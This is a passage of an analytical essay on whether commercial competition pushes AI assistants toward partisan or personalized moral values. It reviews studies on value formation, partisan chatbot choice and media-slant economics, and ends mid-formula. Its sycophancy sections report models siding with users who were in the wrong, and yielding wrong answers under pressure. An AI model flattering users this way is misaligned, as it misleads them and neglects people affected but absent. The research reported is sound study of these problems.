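# Market pressure toward personalized and partisan AI values

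## Impartial, parochial, partisan and personalized AI values

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are commercial products, and people ask them moral and political questions. The companies that sell them compete for users. Some writers expect this competition to create market pressure toward personalized and partisan AI values, meaning that companies will tend to fit the answers to what each group of customers, or each individual customer, already believes. A related concern is that an assistant whose answers reflect its users' loyalties will help keep those loyalties narrow.

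"AI values" here means the moral and political judgments that a system's answers and actions regularly express, whatever their cause and whether or not the system believes anything. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures values this way. It puts many questions on one topic to a model, estimates how far each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral, and treats the averages as the model's value on that topic. The questions have to call for a judgment, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a number, such as the current immigration rate.

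### One question, several answers

Ipsos' *Global Public Attitudes Towards Refugees* (2026) cites the UN refugee agency's estimate that 117.8 million people were living in forced displacement at the end of 2025, and reports that low- and middle-income countries host most refugees. Any competent assistant could report these facts, but assistants with different values would draw different conclusions from them about how much a rich country owes to refugees.

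| Assistant | Its answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| Morally impartial | A great deal. A refugee's safety matters as much as a citizen's, so the country should keep helping, through admission or money spent abroad, until more help would cost its own people about as much as refugees would gain. |
| Parochial | Something, but its own people come first. It should help where the cost to citizens is small. |
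| Politically neutral | People disagree. Some stress the duty to rescue, others the right of a community to decide who joins it. Here are both cases and the relevant facts. |
| Partisan | For every user, the same side's answer: admit more and treat asylum as a right. (A rival product would tell every user to secure the border and admit very few.) |
| Personalized | For a user whose earlier chats suggest sympathy with asylum seekers, admit more. For a user who has complained about immigration, secure the border. |

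These labels span more than one scale. Moral impartiality and parochialism concern whose interests count, and for how much. Moral impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, regardless of which group those who hold them belong to. Parochialism means giving the interests of one's own group more weight, or outsiders' interests little or none. The word describes a pattern of concern and is not meant as an insult. The psychologists Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) say the same about their own use of it in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*.

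A politically neutral AI system presents contested questions without favoring one political side. People often call this impartiality, and so does *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which defines neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. But a system that is neutral between two parties is not morally impartial if both parties ignore foreigners' interests.

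A partisan AI favors one political side in its answers to all users. Where several such systems compete, people with different politics may choose different ones, which is political sorting. Personalization means changing a system's answers according to what it knows or infers about the individual user. Most personalization is harmless adjustment of language, length or difficulty, and it involves values only when it changes the system's judgments. "Tailored AI" covers both partisan and personalized AI, meaning AI whose values fit a group or a single user. Tailoring overlaps with sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, but a tailored answer is not always sycophantic. For example, an assistant could give a nationalist an accurate and well-argued nationalist answer without being sycophantic, as long as it didn't also tell him that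 his false figures were right.

Fitting a user's values is harder than the table suggests, because those values may be inconsistent. Between April and May 2026, Ipsos surveyed 21,521 adults in 29 countries. On average, 66% agreed that people should be able to take refuge in other countries, including the respondent's own, and 49% agreed that their country must close its borders to refugees entirely for now. At least 15% must therefore have agreed with both. An assistant trying to match such a person's values would have to choose between the two opinions, perhaps based only on how the person phrased the question.

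### When impartiality takes a side

A company that wants to sell an assistant that is both morally impartial and politically neutral can't fully achieve both on the issue of refugees, because equal concern for foreigners is itself a position in that dispute.

Early in 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said in an interview that people should love their family first, then their neighbors, community and fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. Religion News Service reports that he accused Democrats and liberals of inverting this order. In a letter that February, quoted in Axios' *Pope jabs Vance, criticizes Trump admin for mass deportations* (2025), Pope Francis replied that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" and must build a fraternity open to everyone. An assistant that weighs a foreign family's safety as heavily as a local family's sides with the pope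 in a dispute that Vance framed as partisan.

Impartial and parochial values can be partly reconciled. In a post that the radio station WLS-AM quoted, Vance asked whether anyone really thinks he owes a distant stranger what he owes his own children. A defender of impartiality can agree that he does not. Children do best when particular adults are responsible for them, so a rule that tells parents to put their own children first may serve all children equally well. The same reasoning can justify states that look after their own citizens first. But it doesn't extend to refugees, whose own states have failed to look after them or have become the danger. So impartial and parochial assistants could agree about schools and pensions and still disagree about asylum.

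The disagreement partly follows party lines. In samples of about 13,000 people each, Waytz and colleagues found that conservatism correlated at −0.41 with valuing universal concern for others and at 0.46 with nationalism. These correlations are substantial for survey research but leave most of the variation unexplained, so many conservatives care about distant strangers and many liberals put the nation first. Particular policies can divide the parties more sharply. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans on the goals of immigration policy, 41% of Democrats and Democratic leaners called taking in refugees very important, compared with 13% of Republicans and Republican leaners.

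Neutrality also has a drawback, because an assistant that lays out the case for and against equal concern treats the refugee's equal standing as one opinion among several. Fisher and colleagues argue more generally that full neutrality is impossible, since even a moderate position is a position and silence tends to favor whoever is already stronger. What looks neutral also depends on the audience. In the Ipsos survey, 78% of Malaysians and 26% of Brazilians wanted their borders closed to refugees, so an answer halfway between the prevailing opinions would differ between the two countries, while an impartial assistant would give a refugee's life the same weight in both.

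Testing whether a model leans left or right reveals little about whose interests it counts, so impartiality needs a separate test. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) came closer to one in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. They asked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements such as that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when others would benefit greatly from it. A human comparison group averaged 3.65. Of the 14 models that answered consistently, 11 scored higher, some above 5.5, but GPT-4 matched the human average and two other large models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, scored about half a point below it. The models are old, and the scale measures willingness to demand sacrifice as well as equal concern. Still, the spread of scores suggests that building a language model doesn't guarantee that it will be impartial.

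### How a model gets its values

Values enter a model at several stages, starting with the text it is trained on. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that a model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text that includes parts of the Internet, and absorbs biases from it along with grammar and facts. The people who wrote that text are not a representative sample of humanity. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes two studies, with tens of thousands of participants from dozens of countries, in which GPT models answered value questionnaires more like people in Western countries, or in countries culturally close to the United States, than like people elsewhere. It reports that US values also persist in Chinese models.

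The company then trains the model further, usually by fine-tuning it on sample answers and then using preference training to make it produce more of the answers that people, or a model of people, rate higher. Bhatia and colleagues tracked how each stage changes a model's stance on topics such as immigration. They fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two popular datasets. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a machine-written set of general tasks, the probability of a neutral stance barely changed, while that of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. The model picked up these stances from the examples, although neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration.

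Standard preference training changed the model's values less, on average. It raised support for immigration by 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the training data, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training did reshape the model. If a company's customers rate answers higher for agreeing with them politically, their ratings contain the contrast in values that standard datasets lack. A company that trains on those ratings could shift its model's politics without deciding to.

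Instructions can also shape a model's behavior after training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, from developers (the businesses that build products on its models) and from users. A church and a secular charity could build on the same model and instruct it to answer in quite different voices, within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI's stated reason for allowing this is that if its models obeyed only instructions it thought good for society, the company would have to rule on morality at large.

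Finally, an assistant's values can vary with the individual user. The assistant may remember earlier conversations, but it can also adapt to much less information. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the user's apparent identity.

Retraining a model is expensive and changes its answers for everyone at once. An instruction or a stored memory costs almost nothing and can differ for every customer, so commercial pressure can probably act fastest through instructions and memory. More capable models also haven't settled on a common set of judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major companies on a questionnaire about basic moral concerns. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative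 sample of people, and the differences grew with capability. Companies therefore have room to compete on values, whether or not they have done so.

### Why parochialism matters

Many changes that people now count as moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, votes for women and legal protection for religious minorities, extended concern or equal standing to groups that had been left out. Philosophers call this inclusivist moral progress. Psychologists study a related idea, the moral circle, which the philosopher Peter Singer described as the boundary between those who deserve moral consideration and those who do not. *Moral expansiveness short form* replaces this sharp boundary with degrees of moral concern, from recognizing someone's basic rights to accepting deep personal obligations toward them. For example, a person can believe that refugees have a right to life without feeling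 a duty to pay for their food.

If progress often takes this form, anything that strengthens parochial values impedes it. Some theorists think evolution gave people a strong disposition to favor their own group, which would make progress harder. The market adds another difficulty because sellers measure customer satisfaction, and the refugees, foreigners, future people and animals who bear the consequences of parochial judgments are rarely customers. An assistant could please everyone who pays for it while treating outsiders badly, and the harm would not appear in its sales figures.

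The extreme outcome is value lock-in, where present values become very hard to revise, even for good reasons. Even without lock-in, tailored AI could delay a moral correction by a generation, which would harm the people waiting for it.

### Where the argument comes from

The economic part of the argument owes much to Matthew Barnett's *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* (2024). Barnett argued that market forces and regulation would shape AI values more than developers' own morals would. He was responding to the common view that the team that builds the first human-level AI will decide its values. Barnett doubted that there would be a clear "first" system. He expected AI to improve gradually as a commercial product, and he observed that companies usually cater to what customers want and lose ground to rivals when they don't. He acknowledged that the cost of building leading systems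 may leave only a few firms and so weaken competition, that a government could take over the industry, and that developers might grow rich enough to wield great power. But he still didn't think developers' values would be the main influence.

Barnett's claim is broader than the worry about partisan AI, and in one respect it counts against that worry. Customers might want honest assistants, or just cheap ones, and regulators might restrict whatever customers ask for. The claim implies tailored values only if users want assistants that agree with them.

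Within a week of Barnett's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted "quite a lot of individual customization" and said that it would make many people uncomfortable. He was speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in an interview reported in Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable" ways* (2024). Asked whether answers might vary by country, he replied, "It'll be different for users with different values," and called the question of countries "somewhat less important". He said OpenAI would refuse a country that wanted its system to endorse killing gay people, but would accept some views that he rejects and another culture might hold. In other remarks from Davos, published by the World Economic Forum (2024), he said that a harder question is who gets to decide the values, the bounds and the defaults. Even a company that lets every user choose has to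 set a default, which is how the system answers when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint.

A year before Altman's statement, OpenAI had promised that users could define their AI's values "within broad bounds". The same passage warned that extreme customization could produce sycophantic systems that amplify people's existing beliefs. OpenAI justified customization on the principle that nobody should hold too much power over what AI says, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) repeats that principle. A company can therefore have reasons other than profit to tailor its product, and the tailoring alone does not show that competition caused it.

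By then, a partisan option also existed. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* described Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an explicitly "anti-woke" alternative to other assistants.

### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

1. Users prefer AI that agrees with their values.
2. This preference is strong enough to govern which system they use.
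3. Sellers gain by meeting it.
4. AI values therefore come to follow those of each group or user.
5. AI that follows existing values holds parochial ones in place.

Conclusion: competition favors AI that entrenches parochialism over impartial AI.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. If a person likes an assistant's politics but still leaves it for one that writes better code, premise 1 is true of that person and premise 2 is false. Premise 3 also depends on how taking a side affects the seller, since it may attract some customers but repel others, or cause trouble with a government. Premise 4 follows only if sellers can match customers' values closely enough and nothing else, such as the law or a company's own principles, stops them. It also leaves open whether sellers would do this with separate partisan systems or with one system that adapts to each user.

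Premise 5 combines two claims, that the values AI would follow are parochial to an important degree and that AI which follows them makes them harder to change. The 49% who told Ipsos they would close the border lend the first claim some support, but the 66% who back a right to refuge count against it. On the second claim, an assistant might only reflect a prejudice that would have lasted just as long without it, or it might argue for the prejudice so well that the user never gives it up. The conclusion follows only if assistants make prejudices last longer on a large scale.

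## Whether users prefer AI that agrees with them

Premise 1 of the argument is that users prefer AI that agrees with their values, and premise 2 is that this preference is strong enough to decide which system they use. Researchers have studied these premises by having people rate answers, choose a system, or say what they want from AI on reflection. These measures can give different results for the same person. For example, someone might enjoy hearing that she was right to leave her sister off a guest list, say in a survey that she values honesty above everything, and keep using whichever assistant her employer pays for.

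Much of the evidence that people like agreeable AI concerns reassurance about their own conduct. The argument about tailored AI depends on people also wanting agreement on political issues such as taxes, policing or refugees, where the results look different.

### Praise and reproach

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people ask AI about their personal conflicts. They first tested 11 widely used models and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. They then used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them.

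Two experiments then measured how people respond to such support. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four posts from the forum and read an AI reply. Half of the replies said the poster was in the right, and half agreed with the forum that the poster was in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

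In both experiments, people rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the system again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence more (by 6% in the first experiment and 8% in the second) and its moral character more (by 6% and 9%). On the live experiment's seven-point scales, ratings rose by about 0.5 points for quality and 0.6 points for intention to return. These effects were consistent but modest, while the effects on how people saw the conflict were larger. People who got supportive replies rated themselves 62% more in the right in the first experiment and 25% more in the second, and they were 28% and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

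The experiments compared a chatbot that defended the user with one that condemned the user, and had no neutral condition. The 9% difference could therefore come mostly from users' dislike of being condemned. An assistant that explained how each person saw the quarrel and let the user decide who was right might have scored as well as the flattering one, or better.

In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the supportive chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Of all the findings in this research, this one is the most closely related to moral impartiality. Like the refugees and foreigners in the larger argument, the other person is affected by the answer but doesn't get to rate it. Users rated the supportive chatbot higher, though nothing suggests that they noticed the omission or wanted it.

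Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the ordinary assistant that Cheng and colleagues had left out. They had 200 people in the United States discuss three policy proposals: stronger content moderation by social media companies, a standard four-day workweek, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid argument. A mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons to support the user and raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

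Naveed and Fain also ran the four versions through standard tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly challenges the model's answers and pushes it toward wrong ones. The table shows the results of that test alongside the ratings people gave after their policy discussions. The rating columns show how many points higher people rated each version than the objective version, on a five-point scale.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
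|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the version that did not defer to them lower than the ordinary model, but they did not rate a more flattering version detectably higher. The ordinary model already agreed with users often. On one test with two possible answers, it sided with the user in 71.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a model that ignored the user's opinion. If these ratings are a guide, a company has little to gain by making a current assistant more agreeable and something to lose by making it less so.

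With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. A more serious problem is that the instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its readiness to agree. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. This matters to anyone who wants to sell an impartial assistant, because if people dislike only the manner, a warmer assistant could disagree with them without putting them off.

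Users may also get little warning that an agreeable assistant is serving them badly. In a companion study, 198 people revised emails with help from the same four versions, and a separate language model rated the final emails about equally good regardless of version.

### Agreement about politics

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to judge which way each answer leaned politically (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, so they were reacting to the text and not to a company's reputation.

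One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition, saying that human life is always valuable, and respondents saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, which respondents saw as neutral.

*AI’s Political Architecture*, from Hall's newsletter Free Systems, describes how people rated AI answers with and without a political slant. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than answers that leaned either way. On its face, this contradicts premise 1, because people who wanted an assistant to share their politics should have rated their own side's answers highest.

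This result may be flawed because the respondents themselves decided which answers were slanted, and people often see views they share as common sense. A Democrat might rate a mildly left-wing answer highly because she agrees with it, but also call it unslanted, so her rating would count as a preference for neutrality. This probably happened to some extent, since Republicans saw more left-wing slant in the models than Democrats did. But it can't explain the whole result. Harrison reports that Democrats perceived a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, so many of them could recognize a slant toward their own side.

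Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also changed the answers, which avoids the problem of perception. When they instructed models to take a neutral stance, the answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex". Respondents found these answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. But most of the original answers leaned left, so making them more neutral also moved them toward Republican views. Republicans could have welcomed the change because they value balance or because the answers had moved closer to their own opinions. The researchers report a modest rise in interest in future use specifically among Republicans, which fits either explanation. Democrats are the better test, because the move toward neutrality made the answers agree with them less.

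The researchers also chose the questions and worded them without a political lean. Someone who asks a loaded question, such as why the government has lost control of the border, may not want a balanced survey of opinion. Hall leaves loaded questions and personalization for later work. In Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he mentions contrary research suggesting that users prefer personalized chatbots that share their political views, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. People who like balance in answers written for a general audience may still like agreement from an assistant that seems to know them.

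Users' preference for political neutrality also does little to help a morally impartial assistant, because moral impartiality implies a position on issues such as refugees. Many users would probably see an assistant that argued for equal concern for foreigners as slanted. It would then lose the approval they give balanced answers, perhaps even from those who agreed with it.

### What people say they want

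When asked in general terms, people say they want the truth. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. But it is easy to favor truthfulness in a survey, where people don't have to hear an unwelcome truth.

Complaints from users tired of flattery are somewhat better evidence. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit community r/ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, because many users who complain about it don't know the term. Some users merely found the praise tiresome, such as one who wanted ChatGPT to answer the question without praising it first. Others tested ChatGPT. One user,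 who relied on it while building a startup, deliberately gave it weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Users also gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, asked a question twice with different framing, or posed as someone else to see whether the verdict changed. Many then wrote instructions telling the model to be more critical.

But Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirmation and said it helped. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy. The study can't show how common either attitude is among users overall, because its search favored people who were already discussing the problem. It does show that some users resent agreement once they recognize it, and that a few will go to another company's model to check.

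Most people may never recognize a chatbot's sycophancy. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants to describe the chatbot they had used, those with the supportive version called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as those with the critical version did. A person who wants an honest adviser can therefore choose a flattering one and believe it is honest. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might shift if the sycophancy became visible, just as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere, but they did not test this.

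Political slant seems easier to spot than personal flattery. Democrats in the Westwood study could see that answers leaned their way, but people discussing their own quarrels apparently couldn't see that the chatbot was siding with them. This may be because anyone who follows politics has heard the other side's arguments and notices when they are missing, while in a private quarrel the user is often the only source for what happened. This difference would help explain why people reward balance in political answers and support in personal ones.

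### Which assistant people pick

Premise 2 is about which system people choose, and ratings of single answers are only indirect evidence of that. The most relevant experiment is Heseltine and colleagues' *Political identity drives choice of large language models—even when accuracy is incentivized* (2026). *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) gives its main results. In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated outputs from four AI systems and later chose a system to help them with a task that paid for accurate answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and to start with either political or general-knowledge questions.

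Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later task, which paid participants for accuracy. Perhaps the payment didn't shrink the gap because participants believed that the system closer to their politics was also more accurate. The payment may not have caused the increase, since participants had also seen more of the systems by the later task.

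Politics influences which system people choose, but many still pick the one further from their own party. Törnberg and colleagues simplify the choice to one between two systems, one closer to each party. A 19.9-point gap then means that about 60% of each party's supporters pick the system closer to them and 40% pick the other. For the first task, the split is about 55 to 45.

The gap between the parties might widen if the systems differed more politically. Törnberg and colleagues model this gap as g = tanh(αd), where α is how strongly people respond to political fit and d is half the difference between the two systems' political distances from the user, as the user perceives them. The experiment measured only g, so the same gap could come from a strong response to a slight difference or a weak response to an obvious one. Either way, the formula implies that doubling the perceived difference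 would raise a gap of 19.9 points to about 38. This extrapolates from a simple model of choice, but it suggests how openly partisan products might divide the public more than today's general assistants do.

Across the experiment, 71% of participants returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four systems. The figures Törnberg and colleagues derive for each condition imply rates of about 77% when participants could see brand names and about 65% when they could not. Seeing the names therefore seems to increase loyalty, but most of it remains without them. Törnberg and colleagues caution that repeat choice can reflect perceived quality or a stable preference as well as habit. They use these results in a simulation where systems learn from their own users and diverge, but the simulation depends on further assumptions about how companies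 train on feedback.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered people a choice between assistants with much plainer political differences. They built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT 5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, while the other searched only right-leaning sites and was instructed to express right-leaning principles. In one of two experiments, 293 Americans picked a chatbot and used it to check eight political headlines. The chatbots weren't labeled liberal or conservative, but participants saw examples of the outlets each would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

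| Participants | Chose the left chatbot | Chose the right chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

The gap between liberals and conservatives is 53 points, far larger than the one Heseltine and colleagues found among general assistants. The two experiments differ too much to compare closely, but a larger gap is what one would expect if people sort more when the political differences are easier to see.

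Liberals may not be more partisan than conservatives, even though more of them chose the chatbot on their own side. Three quarters of moderates also chose the left chatbot, perhaps because they thought its sources were more reliable. If moderates show what people choose when neither chatbot has a partisan appeal, then partisanship shifted conservatives' choices by 40 percentage points and liberals' by only 13. Liberals had less room to shift because most moderates chose the left chatbot, and many liberals may have chosen it for the same reasons as moderates.

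Although people chose chatbots for their politics, they didn't need to share a chatbot's politics to believe it. In He and colleagues' other experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in turn and rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected a false one. The chatbot's perceived politics made no detectable difference for false headlines. For true headlines, a chatbot seen as being on the other side politically raised trust somewhat less, but only when the headline also came from that side. People also believed the chatbots when they were wrong, and trust fell by 0.96 when a chatbot rejected a true headline.

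People who prefer a like-minded assistant may still listen to one that doesn't share their views. A conservative, for example, may pick a right-leaning chatbot but accept a correction from a left-leaning one. This makes it more plausible that a shared assistant could serve people with different politics, at least on matters of fact.

A public accusation of bias may do more damage than a bias people notice themselves. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The study tested attacks on the chatbot's political credibility, like those politicians now make, and found that perceived bias made it less persuasive. The task was harder than checking a headline because ChatGPT had to change an opinion the person already held. If politicians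 keep telling their supporters that an assistant favors the other side, it could become less able to correct those supporters even if its answers stay the same.

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the social network X, where users can ask either Grok or Perplexity to check a claim in a post. In preliminary work cited by He and colleagues, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Republicans tend to choose Grok and Democrats tend to choose Perplexity. The larger number of Republicans on X can't explain this difference, because both chatbots draw their users from X. When people knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, their responses to Grok's checks divided along party lines, but their responses to Perplexity's did not.

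Republicans' preference for Grok is odd if they want answers they agree with. Hall reports that in a test from late summer 2025, respondents who didn't know which model they were reading rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major assistants. The company may have changed Grok's answers since then, but the contrast suggests that people choose an assistant partly based on what they have heard about it and its owner, and that a company might attract a political following with a reputation that its answers don't match.

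### How much politics matters to the choice

An assistant's politics can affect who uses it only if people consider politics when choosing one. A survey of 2,499 adults by the UK government's AI Security Institute, conducted around the time of the 2024 general election, found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote. Hall cites a survey he ran with coauthors, which estimated that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics.

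These figures count people. The share of conversations about politics must be much smaller, since a voter who asked about one party's tax plans and otherwise wanted only recipes and spreadsheet help is still counted. In the British survey, two thirds of chatbot users hadn't consulted one about their vote even during an election. For them, how well the assistant handles everyday tasks probably matters more than how it would discuss politics.

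Politics can still affect which AI people choose, even if they never discuss it with the assistant. People avoid companies whose owners they dislike, and a Republican who uses AI only for programming might refuse a product he considers hostile to people like him. This gives sellers a reason to cultivate a political image, but much less reason to fit the assistant's answers to each customer's values, which the argument about tailored AI requires.

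### How the results can all be true

These findings seem to conflict. People reward an AI that takes their side in a quarrel and choose systems along party lines, but they rate balanced political answers above partisan ones. Many people may like an assistant they regard as neutral best, one that leans their way second, and one that leans the other way least, which would explain most of these results.

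The experiments differ in which of these options they offered. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents could compare neutral answers with slanted ones, and they preferred the neutral ones. The study by He and colleagues offered only a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one, so it could show only which slant participants preferred. Cheng and colleagues' participants got either support or blame. Many participants in these two studies might have chosen a fair-minded alternative if they had been offered one. Naveed and Fain's results don't fit this explanation as well, because their objective version was meant to be fair-minded and people liked it least. But that version argued with people, whereas a neutral answer on the death penalty presents both sides without contradicting the reader. People may be happy to read the other side's arguments as long as the assistant doesn't tell them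 they are wrong.

On this account, political sorting can happen even among people who want neutrality, because they disagree about which systems are neutral. A person can judge a single answer by reading it, but when he chooses a system he has to guess about thousands of answers he hasn't read, and the company's reputation is one of the few things he has to go on. A Republican who has heard that most assistants are "woke" might choose Grok to get straight answers, while a Democrat who wants the same thing might choose Claude. Republicans have particular reason to look for alternatives, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the leading models.

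An experiment could separate this explanation from a simple taste for agreement. Partisans would choose between an assistant they consider neutral and one they know leans their way, then use their choice for several weeks on their own questions. If most chose the neutral one, premise 1 would hold mainly for people who distrust every assistant presented as neutral. If their preference shifted over those weeks toward the one that leans their way, the high ratings for balanced answers would be a poor guide to market demand.

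The case for premise 2 is weaker still, because people in these studies gave up little by choosing a chatbot for its politics. The two chatbots tested by He and colleagues ran on the same model, so neither was better at reasoning or writing. The right-leaning one was slightly less accurate because it relied on different sources, but participants couldn't know that when they chose. On X, asking Grok takes no more effort than asking Perplexity. Heseltine and colleagues did tie money to accuracy, but their participants paid nothing for the systems and lost nothing by switching. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that political identity may matter little compared with quality, price or convenience.

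A customer in the market faces larger differences between assistants. One may write better code, cost less, or hold two years of her conversations. None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether they left an assistant over its politics, and none asked them to pay more for one they agreed with. Cheng and colleagues' 13% figure measures what people said they intended at the end of a single session, and people often don't do what they say they will. The studies don't show how much more a month a typical user would pay, or how much worse an assistant at everyday work she would accept, to have one that shares her politics. If she would give up almost nothing, political agreement will decide sales only between products that are otherwise about equally good.

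## When a seller gains by taking sides

Premise 3 is that sellers gain by giving users the agreement they like. Whether they do depends partly on what their rivals offer. Economists have studied this problem for almost a century, first with shops and political parties and later with newspapers. Newspapers are the best precedent for AI assistants because they also sell information mixed with judgment, and because researchers have long records of how newspapers slanted the news and who bought them.

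### Two shops on one street

The economist Harold Hotelling set out the basic model in *Stability in Competition* (1929). Customers live along a street, two shops sell the same goods at the same price, and everyone goes to the nearer shop. Conversable Economist's *The Excessive Sameness of Politics and Hotelling's Main Street* (2014) illustrates the model with addresses from 1 to 100. If one shop stands at 10 and the other at 11, the second gets nearly all the customers, so the first moves to 12. The shops keep moving past each other until they stand side by side in the middle. Customers would have shorter walks if the shops stood at 25 and 75, but a shop that stayed at 25 would lose business as its rival moved inward.

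Hotelling applied the same reasoning to Republicans and Democrats, treating the range of political opinion as the street. In this model, two AI companies competing for the same public would both offer centrist answers, even if most users wanted something else.

The result depends on having only two sellers and fixed prices. With three sellers, the economist John Kay points out, no arrangement is stable, and as the number grows the sellers end up spaced roughly evenly. If prices can change, customers choose between two shops standing side by side only on price. Each shop can then take the whole market by charging slightly less, and the resulting price war wipes out both shops' profits. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979), showed that Hotelling's conclusion fails once sellers compete on price as well as location. If customers' dislike of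 distance grows with its square, so that a walk twice as long is four times as unpleasant, the two sellers move to opposite ends of the street.

AI companies face some of both conditions. Many people use free versions of assistants, so competitors can't attract them with a lower price. A company that earns advertising money from each user mainly wants more users, which favors staying near the political middle. Companies that sell similar subscriptions have more reason to set themselves apart, but they can do so without politics. For example, an assistant known for writing good code already has some protection from a price war.

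### News for readers who disagree

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) applies Hotelling's model of sellers on a street to media slant. Its example is a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper could headline its story "Recession Fears Grow" and quote an economist who blames the government. Another could report that unemployment had inched up by only 0.2 points and quote an analyst who recommends buying shares. Neither story contains a false statement, but each omits facts that would weaken it.

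In the model, a newspaper receives data d and publishes n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader with belief b gets this much value from the newspaper:

U = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

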